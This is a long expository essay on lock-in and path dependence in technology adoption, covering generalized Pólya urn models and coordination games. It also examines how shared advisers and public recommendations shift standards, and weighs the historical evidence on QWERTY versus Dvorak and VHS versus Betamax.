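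### When lock-in to the other option disappears

The two solutions exist only while 1 − 6φ + φ² is at least zero. They meet at φ = 3 − 2√2, or about 17 per cent, where both equal about 29 per cent and the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it. Pemantle's article *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* shows that a share can settle at some such points, and this is one of them. If the advice share is even slightly larger, the point disappears, the curve lies above the diagonal everywhere short of x = 1, and B can no longer lock in permanently, however far ahead it is.

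Escape can still take a very long time. Suppose A has 5 per cent of a large market and the advice share is 20 per cent. The advice lifts A quickly at first, but by around 30 per cent, A's share of new adoptions is only about two percentage points higher than its share of existing ones. The total number of adoptions must grow roughly 18,000-fold before A reaches half. Few markets grow that much, so in practice B could stay dominant for as long as the choice between them matters.

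The 17 per cent figure also depends heavily on the adoption function. Under the proportional rule, any advice share above zero eventually eliminates lock-in to B. For the majority-of-three rule, the same algebra gives a limit of one ninth, about 11 per cent. If everyone who does not follow the adviser copies the current leader, the limit is 50 per cent.

*Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* (2011) describes a model similar to this last case. Independent voters choose the correct candidate with probability q, while herders, a fraction p of all voters, copy whoever is ahead. If the wrong candidate leads, only independents vote correctly, so the correct candidate gets a share (1−p)q of new votes. The wrong candidate can stay ahead if this share is less than half, which requires p to exceed 1 − 1/(2q). For q = 0.6, the limit is about 17 per cent of voters, which matches the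 figure above only by coincidence. If 30 per cent are herders, the formulas in *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn* (2020) give the correct candidate a final share of either 42 or 72 per cent. The independents' leaning acts like persistent advice, and early luck can defeat it more easily when a larger share of voters are herders.

Predicting the effect of advice therefore requires measuring f. *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015) describes one possible design, in which people guess which of two urns is in use after they receive a private clue and the totals of earlier guesses. Their choices at different totals trace out the curve of f. But a curve from such a puzzle might not apply to people choosing software or a legal clause.

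### Path dependence and increasing returns are different things

The coin-tossers and copiers above show that increasing returns can occur without lasting effects of history. Scott Page's essay *Path Dependence* (2006) argues more generally that neither implies the other.

Page's example of path dependence without increasing returns is an urn with four colours. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while drawing green adds brown and drawing brown adds green. Every draw therefore makes its own colour less likely the next time. Suppose red balls are charging points, maroon balls are electric cars, green balls are petrol stations and brown balls are petrol cars. A new charging point attracts an electric car, so the next addition is slightly less likely to involve another charging point. But painting the red balls maroon and the green balls brown turns this into the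 ordinary Pólya urn, so the balance between electric and petrol depends permanently on early draws.

The example works because of how Page sorts the balls. Charging points alone don't have increasing returns, but the electric system as a whole does. The example therefore supports the claim that complementary products or institutions can create path dependence better than it supports the claim that increasing returns are unnecessary at every level. Finding a possible lock-in requires examining the whole system, because each part alone may appear to have diminishing returns.

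For the reverse case, Page gives both colours increasing returns but makes them much stronger for brown. The urn begins with one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, which raises maroon's chance from 1/3 to 2/5. Drawing brown in round t adds 2^t brown balls. Someone eventually draws brown, and brown's share tends to 100 per cent in every history. Page thinks petrol cars won this way because drivers could carry petrol in a can and most Americans lived in the countryside. He thinks a million reruns of history would nearly all end the same way. His reasoning plausibly explains why petrol cars beat electric cars, but it does little to explain why they beat steam cars, Arthur's example, which also burned liquid fuel.

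Page also argues that increasing returns can create path dependence only if the options exclude each other in some way. Suppose two kinds of machine cost $5 each, and person i (numbered from 1 to 5) values either kind at 2i dollars plus $2 for each person who already owns that kind. Persons 3, 4 and 5 will buy at once. Person 2 will buy a kind once one person owns it, and person 1 once two people do. If people can own both kinds, all five eventually buy both, whatever the order of sales. If each can own only one, the first sale can determine which kind everyone buys. In an urn model, the options exclude each other because each adopter adds a single ball. Advice to use a tool that works alongside its rivals may therefore spread the tool without displacing anything.

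Page denies that the Pólya urn is strictly path dependent, because the order of past draws doesn't matter once the totals are known. He calls dependence on the totals alone "phat dependence". David calls the urn path dependent because its history determines where it ends up. They disagree about terminology, but an early extra ball matters under either definition because it changes the later draws and hence the totals.

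Order does matter when adopters arrive in growing waves. In another of Page's urns, each draw sets the colour of a whole wave of new balls, and the waves double in size (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The latest wave always makes up about half the urn, so a late draw can overturn a long-standing lead. Page writes that this urn does not converge, but a theorem in Pemantle's survey implies that it does, with one colour eventually taking almost everything. Reinforcement is only proportional here, and the near-monopoly comes from many people moving together. A shared adviser that sends each new wave of users to a single option could have a similar effect, and in a fast-growing market its most recent recommendation might matter more than its first.

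### What urns leave out

A difference in quality is easy to add to the urn. Suppose B is better, so that its term in the adoption function counts double. Under the proportional rule, B then takes over in the long run, whichever option leads at first. Under the squared rule, A can still win, but only if its share gets above about two thirds, rather than one half. The advice share that rules out lock-in to B rises from about 17 to about 27 per cent. Above that level, A would eventually take the whole market despite being worse. An inferior standard can last without continuing advice only if reinforcement is stronger than proportional.

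The urn model also leaves out pricing. Discounts that win over a steady fraction of new adopters would work like advice, but the adoption function would then depend on what a firm can afford as well as on popularity.

A two-colour urn cannot gain new options, so a colour that leads the other has no further competitors. Franchini discusses urns in which discoveries add new colours, and some of these urns sustain a steady flow of novelties.

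Balls also never leave the urn, which gives the earliest adopters a permanent influence. In practice, people replace their phones, firms close and legislators repeal laws. In Page's "forgetting" urn, each added ball disappears after a fixed number of rounds, so only recent choices count. This urn has a limited number of possible contents and can get from any of them to any other. Page points out that, under a fixed rule, such a system has the same long-run average whatever happened early on. Permanent lock-in is then impossible, but early events may affect a large system for so long that the long-run average is useless as a prediction.

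## Models in which adopters look ahead

In the urn models and in Arthur's main model, adopters respond only to choices that others have already made. But someone who buys a machine to use for ten years also cares about who will adopt the same standard later. When adopters try to anticipate each other's choices, a standard can win because people expect it to win. A public recommendation can change those expectations without changing the standard itself.

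### Expectations that fulfil themselves

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, had consumers guess how many users each firm's product would have before anyone bought anything. Firms then decide how much to sell, and an outcome counts as an equilibrium only if the guesses turn out to be right. Each consumer will pay a basic amount for the product plus v(y), the value of belonging to a network of y users. If the products are incompatible, a firm can charge

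price = A + v(expected users of this firm) − total sales of all firms

where A is the highest basic amount any consumer would pay. If consumers expect one of two identical firms to be larger, that firm can charge more, so it sells more, and the expectation comes true.

The same costs and tastes can therefore produce several outcomes. Either firm might take the whole market, or the two might share it equally. One firm can hold the whole market if v(A) is at least A. It then sells at least A units, and a rival with no expected users stays out because its price under the formula would be zero or less.

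The model doesn't explain where expectations come from, and it assumes that all consumers share them. A widely used adviser could be one source. Expectations about each firm's network matter much less when products are compatible, because consumers then care only about the total number of users. Katz and Shapiro find that full compatibility produces a single equilibrium, in which the firms sell equal amounts. They also find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it.

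### Paying for early users

A sponsor is someone who owns a technology and can profit from its later success, which gives them a reason to sell it below cost at first. In *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, Katz and Shapiro (1986) studied how this affects which technology wins. Farrell and Klemperer explain the mechanism with early and late buyers. Suppose there is one of each. The late buyer will pay up to 10 to be compatible with the early one, and the technology that loses the early sale leaves the market.

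| | Cost of supplying the early buyer | Cost of supplying the late buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 10 |

If neither technology has a sponsor, competing suppliers sell both at cost. The early buyer chooses A at 6 over B at 8, and the late buyer also chooses A, although B would be cheaper overall. If each technology has a sponsor, A's sponsor expects to make 4 on the late sale and can cut its early price to 2. B's sponsor expects to make 8 and can cut its early price to zero, so B wins.

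Sponsorship can also lead to the adoption of the more expensive technology. If supplying the late buyer with B costs 5, B's total rises to 13. A still wins if both have sponsors, since B's sponsor can't lower its early price below 3. But if nobody owns A, its early price stays at 6 and B's sponsor can undercut it. Even with two sponsors, later costs can have too much influence in the 1986 model, because the loser stays in the market and limits what the winner can charge. A low later cost therefore raises a sponsor's own future profit and reduces its rival's. Farrell and Klemperer think the more common problem is that later advantages affect early prices too little, because firms have to predict future profits and fund early price cuts before those profits arrive.

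### Moving too late and too early

In 1985, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether users could get stuck with an old standard when all of them would prefer a new one. They should not get stuck if they choose one after another and know each other's preferences. The last user will switch if everybody else has, the second-to-last user knows this, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier user, so the first can safely switch. Farrell and Klemperer find this argument fairly convincing for two users but much less so for many, because the first must trust a long chain of other people's reasoning. When users disagree about which standard is best, those who choose earlier have more influence.

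Gradual change is harder because the first people to switch bear most of the temporary losses from incompatibility, as Farrell and Saloner (1986) point out in *Installed Base and Compatibility*. A worthwhile change may therefore never start, a problem they call excess inertia. The opposite problem, excess momentum, arises because newcomers who choose a new standard ignore the losses of those they leave behind. Suppose 100 newcomers would each gain 2 units by choosing a new standard over the old one, while 100 existing users, who can't switch, would each lose 5. The newcomers choose the new standard and gain 200 units in total, while the existing users lose 500. Katz and Shapiro (1992), in *Product Introduction with Network Externalities*, also give conditions under which a market rushes into new, incompatible technologies.

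Advice to adopt something new could therefore correct excess inertia or worsen excess momentum. Firms already try to influence when people adopt. Farrell and Saloner find that a temporary price cut can permanently keep a rival out, and that announcing a product before it is ready can be critical to its success. An announcement gives people a reason to wait instead of joining the old standard.

### A recommendation that changes no payoffs

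Two firms that exchange files must each choose a format. Format A is better if both firms use it but useless to a firm that adopts it alone, while format B works fairly well whatever the other firm chooses. The table gives the payoff to one firm.

| | The other firm picks A | The other firm picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick A | 5 | 0 |
| Pick B | 3 | 4 |

If the firm believes the other will pick A with probability p, it expects 5p from A. From B it expects 3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − p. It should therefore pick A only if

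5p > 4 − p

which means p > 2/3. If both firms are confident in A, both choose it and get 5. If both doubt it, they choose B and get 4, and neither gains by changing alone. A firm that thinks the other is equally likely to pick either format expects 2.5 from A and 3.5 from B. Game theorists call B risk-dominant because it is the better choice against an even chance.

If a trade association recommends A, and each firm concludes that the other will follow the recommendation with probability 80 per cent, A has an expected payoff of 4 and B only 3.2. Both firms therefore choose A, even though the recommendation has not changed any payoff in the table. The association could have selected B more easily, because a firm will choose B if it thinks the probability of the other choosing B is above one-third.

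This differs from the effect of the advice share in the earlier models. In a large population with these payoffs, people who follow advice unconditionally make A the best choice for everyone else only if they are more than two thirds of adopters. But a public recommendation can lead adopters to choose A with far fewer such people, as long as the others expect each other to follow it.

Farrell and Klemperer cite research on 56K modems, whose adoption stalled while two equally good but incompatible standards competed. Adoption picked up after the International Telecommunication Union issued a third standard, which people expected others to use. AM stereo radio also had several comparable standards, but the American regulator did not take the lead, and radio stations avoided explicit coordination for fear of antitrust law. Adoption was slow, perhaps partly because demand was weak.

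The effect of advice depends on whether adopters know that others received it. Suppose an adviser privately recommends A to 60 per cent of firms, and the rest pick B. Even if a recipient is sure that every other recipient will follow the advice, its partner has only a 60 per cent chance of picking A. Every recipient should therefore pick B. The same happens if all firms receive the advice but each believes that only 60 per cent did.

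Knowing that your partner received the recommendation may not be enough either. If your partner doubts that you received it, they may play safe, and then your best choice is to play safe too. Publishing the recommendation removes these doubts because everyone can see that everyone else can see it. Advice in a private conversation with an AI system doesn't remove them, unless users assume that others are asking the same system and getting the same answer.

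Even firms that agree to move from B to A may fail if they can't switch at exactly the same moment. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz in which small random delays affect each firm's switching date. With the payoffs above, a firm that moves first loses 4 units a day until the other follows, while a firm that moves last loses 2. A firm will therefore want to delay slightly if its chance of being first is above one third. One of the two firms must have at least a 50 per cent chance of being first, so it delays, which gives the other the same reason to delay, and they can't settle on any date. A period in which both firms can use both formats would reduce the loss from moving first.

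### Why public signals get extra weight

Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) studies a less abrupt kind of coordination. Each person wants to choose a number close to both an unknown true value and the numbers others choose. Everyone sees the same public estimate of the true value, and each person also has a private one. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching others. Let α and β be the precision of the public estimate and of each private estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error.

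Someone interested only in accuracy would give the public estimate a weight of α/(α + β). In the model's equilibrium, its weight is

α / (α + β(1 − r))

This weight is larger because the public estimate is also evidence of what others will do. If α = 1, β = 4 and r = 0.8, the weight rises from 20 to about 56 per cent. A public estimate that is 10 units too high then raises the average choice by 5.6 units instead of 2, while errors in private estimates cancel out across a large population. Each person is responding sensibly to the fact that others see the same estimate.

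With these values, the public estimate makes people less accurate. The average squared distance from the true value rises from 0.25 when they have only private estimates to about 0.36 when they also have the public one. But Svensson (2006) argues in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original article, that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. In a reply with the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong call the comment an important contribution that opens a debate about the size of the effect.

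The formula largely supports Svensson. Adding a public estimate reduces accuracy only if r is above one half and α is below (2r − 1)β. In the example, the public estimate must be less than 60 per cent as precise as a private one for that to happen. An adviser at least as accurate as the individuals it advises would therefore improve average accuracy, despite the extra weight they give it.

The model also treats matching others as a zero-sum contest. But users of a shared standard benefit from matching, so giving extra weight to public signals may help them. In experiments on similar games, people have given public signals less weight than the theory predicts. Still, Murayama (2025) finds that someone at the edge of a network may withhold a useful signal to keep well-connected people from overreacting to it.

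### How long does a convention last?

In 1993, Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied populations in which people keep revising their choices and occasionally make mistakes. In Young's model, adopters respond to a sample of recent choices, while in the other model they respond to the population's current choices. If mistakes are rare and independent, both populations eventually leave any convention, but in a game like the one with two file formats, they spend nearly all their time at the risk-dominant option, here B.

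Suppose ten firms play that game in rounds. In each round, every firm chooses its best response to the group's previous choices, but has a 5 per cent chance of picking the other format by mistake. If the group is using A, four mistakes in the same round reduce A's share to 60 per cent, which is below two thirds, and everyone then switches to B. If the group is using B, seven firms must make mistakes in the same round before everyone switches to A. On average, the group takes about 970 rounds to leave A and about 12 million to leave B. It therefore spends more than 99.99 per cent of its time using B, although every firm would be better off if they all used A.

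However, with 100 firms, leaving A takes 34 mistakes in one round, and the average wait for that is about 8 billion billion rounds. Even at one round a second, that is longer than the universe has existed, so an early push towards A would in practice be permanent.

Glenn Ellison replied, also in 1993, that the wait can be much shorter if people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 firms form a ring and each exchanges files only with the firms on either side. A firm now picks A only if both neighbours use it. If two adjacent firms pick B by mistake, each gives the other a reason to keep it, and the next firm on each side switches to B. The block of B users grows by two firms a round and covers the ring within 49 rounds. With a 5 per cent error rate, two adjacent mistakes occur every few rounds. A pair of firms that picks A by mistake in a ring of B users switches straight back.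 How long an early push lasts therefore depends partly on which firms need to match each other.

These waiting times also assume that firms make mistakes independently, which may not hold when they receive the same advice. The next table is a new calculation for the earlier example of 100 firms that respond to the whole group. All of them are using A when an adviser starts recommending B, and firms that ignore the advice keep the 5 per cent error rate.

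| Advice share | Average wait before the group leaves A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8 billion billion rounds |
| 10% | 1.2 million rounds |
| 20% | 65 rounds |
| 30% | 2 rounds |

Once the group has moved to B, it would normally stay there even if the adviser stopped giving advice. Moving the group from B to A just as quickly would require an advice share of about 65 per cent. A common adviser can therefore create or end a lock-in, but in this game it can move people to the worse, safer option much more easily than to the better one. Switching costs, which the example leaves out, would raise both thresholds.

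### Can sponsors and buyers undo a harmful lock-in?

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many of the problems that economists attribute to network effects. Spulber makes the related objection that theories of lock-in assume that consumers fail to coordinate.

A sponsor can sometimes solve the coordination problem with a contract. Suppose both firms use B and the owner of A offers them the same contract. A firm that adopts A pays the owner 0.5 if the other firm also adopts it, and receives 4.5 if the other does not. Adopting A is then worth 4.5 whatever the other firm does, while B is worth at most 4, so both firms accept without having to trust each other. The owner collects 1 unit in total and pays no compensation.

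Both must trust the owner, however. Farrell and Klemperer note that a new supplier might lack the money to keep such promises, and buyers might suspect a catch in the small print. Some buyers might also take the compensation without really trying to use the product. Contracts like this are uncommon, and the two economists suspect this is because the contracts are hard to make work, rather than because nobody needs them.

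The remedy also requires an owner, which an open file format or a legal rule may not have. If the incumbent has an owner, that owner can cut prices too, and may be able to afford the cuts for longer.

Buyers' expectations must also respond to better offers. Farrell and Klemperer find that if buyers expect one another to choose the best deal, firms compete much as they would if their products were compatible. But if buyers expect a famous firm to win whatever its rivals offer, that firm can keep the market with a worse product and charge extra for its large network. An adviser would encourage the first expectation if it compared current offers, and the second if it habitually named the best-known product.

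A large buyer can sometimes start the change alone, because its move gives many others a reason to follow. Farrell and Klemperer give the example of AOL, whose choice of browser mattered in the contest between Netscape and Microsoft. Small buyers don't have this influence, and knowing which option is better may not help them. In the file-format game, both firms know that A is better, but each should still choose B unless it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will choose A.

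## The disputed cases of QWERTY and videocassettes

The models above show how a small event could decide a contest between standards, but not that one ever has. Economists looking for evidence have mostly argued over two cases, QWERTY's win over other keyboard layouts and VHS's win over Betamax in video recorders. In each case, it helps to ask whether the losing option was better, whether the events that decided the contest were small, and whether switching later would have repaid its cost. These questions need separate answers because chance can select the better option, and a worse one can win for large and predictable reasons.

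### How QWERTY spread

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the best-known account of the keyboard's history, begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Pressing a key on his machine swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper carriage. Bars struck in quick succession could jam, and because the typist couldn't see the printing point, a stuck bar might print the same letter many times before anyone noticed. Sholes started with an alphabetical keyboard and spent six years rearranging it to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics made most of the remaining changes.

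QWERTY's early lead was small. The typewriter cost $125, the business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and the United States had at most about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival typewriters with no typebars to jam soon appeared. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

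David credits QWERTY's success to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was more useful to an office that could easily hire people trained on its layout, and the training was more useful to typists if many offices had matching machines. Typewriter makers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn a skill, so the makers adapted to the typists. David likens this to a Pólya urn, in which each typist who learns QWERTY makes the next one more likely to learn it.

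One of the inventors had noticed both effects before the first machine went on sale. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) went through about 600 letters and documents from Sholes's circle. In November 1872, Sholes's partner James Densmore tried a new arrangement of the keys and complained that he "had to unlearn as well as learn". He added that it was better for all the machines to have the same keyboard.

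### Contests, schools and jammed typebars

Popular histories often credit QWERTY's victory to an 1888 typing contest, which a touch typist won on a Remington. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied that typists using other keyboards won other well-known contests, so one victory can't have settled the matter. Puffert thinks this reply misses David's point. In David's fuller account, the contest had the modest effect of showing that touch typing worked, at a time when schools and manuals taught it only for QWERTY.

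The contest nudged typists towards QWERTY only once, while the schools did so with each new class, so the schools are the more plausible cause of its dominance. If there was a small event, it was that the first teachers of touch typing happened to use Remingtons. But Remington was already a leading maker, so their choice may not have been much of an accident.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that rival makers could have trained typists when they sold machines to new offices. Puffert points out that they give no evidence that makers did this while QWERTY was taking over. Records of who trained the typists of the 1890s would help settle the question more than another account of a typing contest. If rival makers trained many of them, QWERTY's advantage in the schools can't explain much of its success. Liebowitz and Margolis also infer from the fierce competition among makers that those who adopted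 QWERTY must have found it the most effective layout. That is possible, but competition would also have pushed makers towards QWERTY if buyers wanted it only because typists already knew it.

The economist Neil Kay offers a different explanation, that QWERTY succeeded because it prevented jams. The typebars of the early Remingtons hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. With 26 letters and only 44 bars, some letters had to be neighbours. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay counted how often letters on neighbouring bars occur together in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. With QWERTY, this happens 146 times, about once every 1,000 words. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay repeated the count with a Dickens novel and Remington's 1896 model. The table also includes the Dvorak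 layout, designed in the 1930s.

| Layout | Risky letter pairs in *Life on the Mississippi* | Risky letter pairs in *A Tale of Two Cities* |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 158 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 5,099 |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 9,649 |

Kay has drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of count. The 2011 paper presents it as strong support for David and Arthur, because a temporary mechanical problem shaped a standard that outlasted it. By 2013 Kay had published *Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins*. In *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, Kay summarises that article as arguing that QWERTY's success was no accident, because the design was deliberate and came close to the best possible solution for its time.

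The counts are good evidence of design. Kay strengthens the case by finding that the French, German and Italian versions of the keyboard each moved a few letters to suit the letter pairs of their own language. The counts are much weaker evidence about whether QWERTY would win again if history were rerun. Typewriters without typebars had no such jams to prevent, so QWERTY lost its advantage on those machines. Galbraith and Kay also report that some swaps of letters would have kept the risky pairs just as rare. If Sholes had made one of those swaps, the same machine could have succeeded with a slightly different keyboard, and people might be using that one today.

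Kay's and David's explanations can both be right about different periods. A layout that rarely jammed may have helped Remington sell enough machines for schools to teach on them. The supply of trained typists may then have kept the layout in use after better machines had removed the original reason for it.

The origin of the layout is also disputed. Kooperberg (2015) summarises research by Koichi and Motoko Yasuoka, who trace it to telegraph operators who tested the alphabetical keyboard, found it awkward for transcribing Morse code and asked for changes. This need not conflict with Kay's counts, because Sholes could have met the operators' requests while keeping risky letters apart, and in either case he was solving a problem of the 1870s.

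Two popular stories about the design are harder to believe. One is that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. He often wrote about speed in his correspondence, and in 1877 he calculated that typing 60 words a minute leaves only a sixth of a second for each letter. The other is that Remington put all the letters of TYPE WRITER in the top row so that salesmen could type the name quickly. Galbraith and Kay now think this is unlikely. Kay calculated in 2011 that a random arrangement would put all those letters in the top row only about once in 5,000 tries. But E and I had to move there to prevent jams, and with those two in place, the odds for the other five are about one in 760. That is still a striking coincidence, although someone looking for patterns afterwards could have found many other words equally striking.

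### Was another keyboard better?

When typewriter makers converged on QWERTY in the 1890s, its rival was the Ideal keyboard. David calls the Ideal more sensible but gives no measured typing speeds. Nearly all the argument has been about the layout that August Dvorak and William Dealey patented in 1936. If Dvorak is faster, people may be typing more slowly today because of an old choice. But that wouldn't show that buyers in the 1890s chose badly, since the Dvorak layout didn't exist yet.

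David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which supposedly showed that retraining typists on Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page on an MIT website, the fourteen typists in the Navy's 1944 study needed an average of 52 hours of training to match their old QWERTY speeds. The Navy also concluded in its report that typists' skill improved eleven times as fast when they retrained on Dvorak as when they practiced further on QWERTY.

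The study had serious flaws. Liebowitz and Margolis objected, in a piece that Dietz (1999) reposted as *The Myth of the Superiority of the Dvorak Keyboard*, that the two groups of typists were not comparable and that the Navy measured their progress in different ways. The difference in measurement can matter because a typist's first test on an unfamiliar keyboard is usually the worst, so progress looks larger when measured from that test than from an average of the first few. The study's author also had a conflict of interest. Galbraith and Kay cite a 1961 history that identifies him as Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who stood to earn licence fees if the government adopted his patent.

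A decade later, the federal government considered switching and commissioned a test from Earl Strong. His 1956 report compared 20 typists and found that those on the Dvorak layout were less accurate in both one-minute and five-minute tests. He concluded that the results couldn't justify adopting Dvorak, and official interest ended. Galbraith and Kay call the experiment carefully controlled and unbiased. But a post in *Dvorak keyboard*, an online forum thread, quotes a September 1949 letter in which Strong opposes buying new keyboards and retraining typists. If the letter is genuine, he had made up his mind before he ran the test. His measurements could still be right, but this is a reason for someone with no stake in the result to repeat the test with more than 20 typists.

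The best estimates of the Dvorak keyboard's advantage are far smaller than its promoters claimed. Its inventor put the gain at 35 per cent, and Apple's advertising in the 1980s promised 20 to 40 per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis cite three ergonomic studies that found gains of 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent, and conclude that Dvorak has no clear advantage. According to Puffert, the ergonomics researcher Donald Norman puts the difference at about 10 per cent. These figures suggest that trained typists may be slightly faster on Dvorak, but they are too small and uncertain to support the claim that a plainly inferior keyboard became the standard.

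Recent work has not closed the gap in the evidence. Galbraith and Kay score layouts by how often common letter sequences alternate between hands, which tends to make typing faster. QWERTY scores better than Dvorak and several newer designs. But the score covers only ten letter pairs and five three-letter sequences, and they did not measure anyone's typing. A fair test would randomly assign beginners to learn QWERTY or Dvorak and measure their speed after a year or more.

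Anderson, Mirka and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of Alternative Keyboards Using Learning Curves*, measured real typing, though only over a short period. Sixteen people who normally used QWERTY typed the same 225-character passage on several keyboards. They took about 40 seconds on QWERTY and 181 seconds on their fifth attempt with Dvorak. Their Dvorak times fell by about 21 per cent with each doubling of the number of attempts. If that pace continued, they would match their QWERTY speed after about 430 attempts, or roughly 7 hours of typing. Among three people who made twenty attempts, times fell by only 14 per cent with each doubling, and the same calculation gives about 72 hours. The experiment shows that switching slows typists at first, but it doesn't establish precisely how long the slowdown lasts or which layout is eventually faster.

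### Would switching repay its cost?

A typist who loses 52 hours of work to retraining would have to become 65 per cent faster to recover them within ten eight-hour days. The next table gives a new calculation of how long recovery takes at different gains in speed, for someone who types for 20 hours a week and someone who types for two.

| Gain in speed | Typing needed to recover 52 hours | At 20 hours a week | At 2 hours a week |
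|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2,260 hours | 2.2 years | 22 years |
| 5% | 1,040 hours | 1 year | 10 years |
| 10% | 520 hours | 6 months | 5 years |
| 65% | 80 hours | 4 weeks | 40 weeks |

Liebowitz and Margolis maintain that retraining could never be profitable. That is almost certainly true for people who type occasionally. It is less clear for a full-time typist with a long career ahead, who might recover the time spent retraining in a year or two if the ergonomic studies are right and 52 hours of retraining is enough. But the 52-hour figure comes from Dvorak's own study, and if the true figure is twice as large, so are all the times in the table.

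Even if switching to Dvorak was worthwhile, it might not have happened. David notes that an employer who paid for retraining could lose the typist to another firm. Typists had little reason to pay for it themselves. Galbraith and Kay observe that certificates often required only 30 or 40 words a minute with few errors, and that extra speed did little to help someone find a job. In the days of mechanical typewriters, a Dvorak typist also needed to find an office with a Dvorak machine.

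Switching to Dvorak usually no longer requires a different machine. The Apple IIc of the 1980s had a switch that changed the keyboard to Dvorak, and almost any modern computer can rearrange its keys in software. A user who works on one computer can now switch alone, yet very few do. This is hard to explain if Dvorak has a large advantage, but easier if the advantage is small, since each user still has to relearn how to type.

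Beginners are a better test, because they have nothing to unlearn. If Dvorak were much faster, a child learning to type would gain by starting with it. Most start with QWERTY, which schools teach and shared computers use, so network effects have weakened but not disappeared. Many people also type with a few fingers and no formal training, and would gain little from a layout designed for ten-finger typists.

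The economist Brad DeLong draws a different lesson from the poor evidence. A comment on *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a blog post hostile to David and Arthur, quotes a 2005 message in which DeLong accepts that nobody knows which keyboard is better. He thinks this is itself a failure, because a good system for setting standards would have found out after more than a century. His argument has some force, since a good trial would cost little compared with even a 2 per cent saving across millions of typists, and no single firm could collect most of that saving. However, if the gain would not cover the cost of retraining, knowing its exact size would change few decisions for people who can already type, and would be most useful to schools.

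David wrote in his 1985 article that competition "drove the industry prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". Liebowitz and Margolis treat this as the article's central claim and as an accusation of market failure, while Puffert calls it a minor remark. David later replied that market failure is a concept from the analysis of markets at rest, while path dependence describes how a process unfolds, so evidence against market failure does not refute path dependence. The blog post dismisses this reply as a retreat and quotes a comment by Arthur, who still thought the right question was whether markets can lock in inferior outcomes.

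David's logic is sound, but calling QWERTY "the wrong system" was a claim about efficiency, and the evidence for it was poor. He still has a good case that typists' training and typewriter makers' choices reinforced each other and kept the layout in use after its mechanical purpose had gone. But this is inferred from the timing of events, because nobody has measured how strongly each affected the other.

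### VHS and Betamax

Sony began selling Betamax in 1975, about a year before JVC introduced the competing VHS format in Japan. Liebowitz and Margolis emphasized this order in their *Reason* article "Typing Errors" (1996) because, in a simple account of lock-in, the first product to attract customers should have won. Arthur's model doesn't require the first product to win, because a rival can still overtake a small early lead.

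In 1990 Arthur used the contest to illustrate lock-in. Video shops stocked more films for whichever system had more users, and new buyers chose the system with more films to rent, so a slight early lead could grow until one system had the whole market. He tentatively suggested that if Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed, the market had not made the best choice.

The only detailed business history in this debate is a 1992 article by Michael Cusumano, Yiorgos Mylonadis and Richard Rosenbloom. Puffert reports that they found the feedback through video shops was real and explains why Sony eventually withdrew Betamax. But the rental market developed only after VHS was well ahead, so it can't explain how VHS took the lead.

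They attribute the lead to three differences in strategy. JVC shared VHS with several major manufacturers, while Sony went ahead without major partners. The VHS group quickly built a large manufacturing capacity. JVC also chose a longer playing time, while Sony chose a smaller cassette. The first Betamax tapes held one hour, too short for an entire American football game, and the first VHS tapes held two.

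Feedback may have started before the rental market existed. Cusumano and colleagues present evidence that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others backing it and expected it to become the standard. They do not explain why anyone expected a single winner. Rosenbloom later told Puffert that the firms had largely foreseen a market for recorded films. If so, this was a contest of expectations, as in the models where adopters look ahead, and each new alliance was also a public signal about which system would win.

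Liebowitz and Margolis's simpler explanation is that VHS won because consumers wanted its longer playing time. They also present substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better system for home use, and Puffert thinks they refute the idea that an inferior system won. But their explanation does not rule out feedback. Longer playing time could have put VHS ahead, and the choices of manufacturers, shops and renters could then have turned that lead into a monopoly.

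Whether VHS needed feedback to win depends partly on how long its advantage in playing time lasted. Puffert treats the advantage as temporary, since only the early Betamax tapes were too short for a football game. A temporary advantage that produced a permanent victory would be a clear case of path dependence. But Liebowitz argued in 2002 that the advantage was permanent. The larger VHS cassette held more tape, so for any given playing time the tape could run faster, which gives a better picture. Sony could lengthen its recordings by slowing the tape, but at the same playing time its picture would be somewhat worse as long as its cassettes were smaller. If consumers cared about this difference, VHS might have won most contests that began with these two designs.

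The deciding events were major decisions by large companies trying to set the standard. They were still contingent, because Sony could have chosen a bigger cassette or found more partners, and its managers could not foresee how much either would matter. So the videocassette case fits a model in which early advantages grow, but it offers little support for the idea that a few random customers decided the result.

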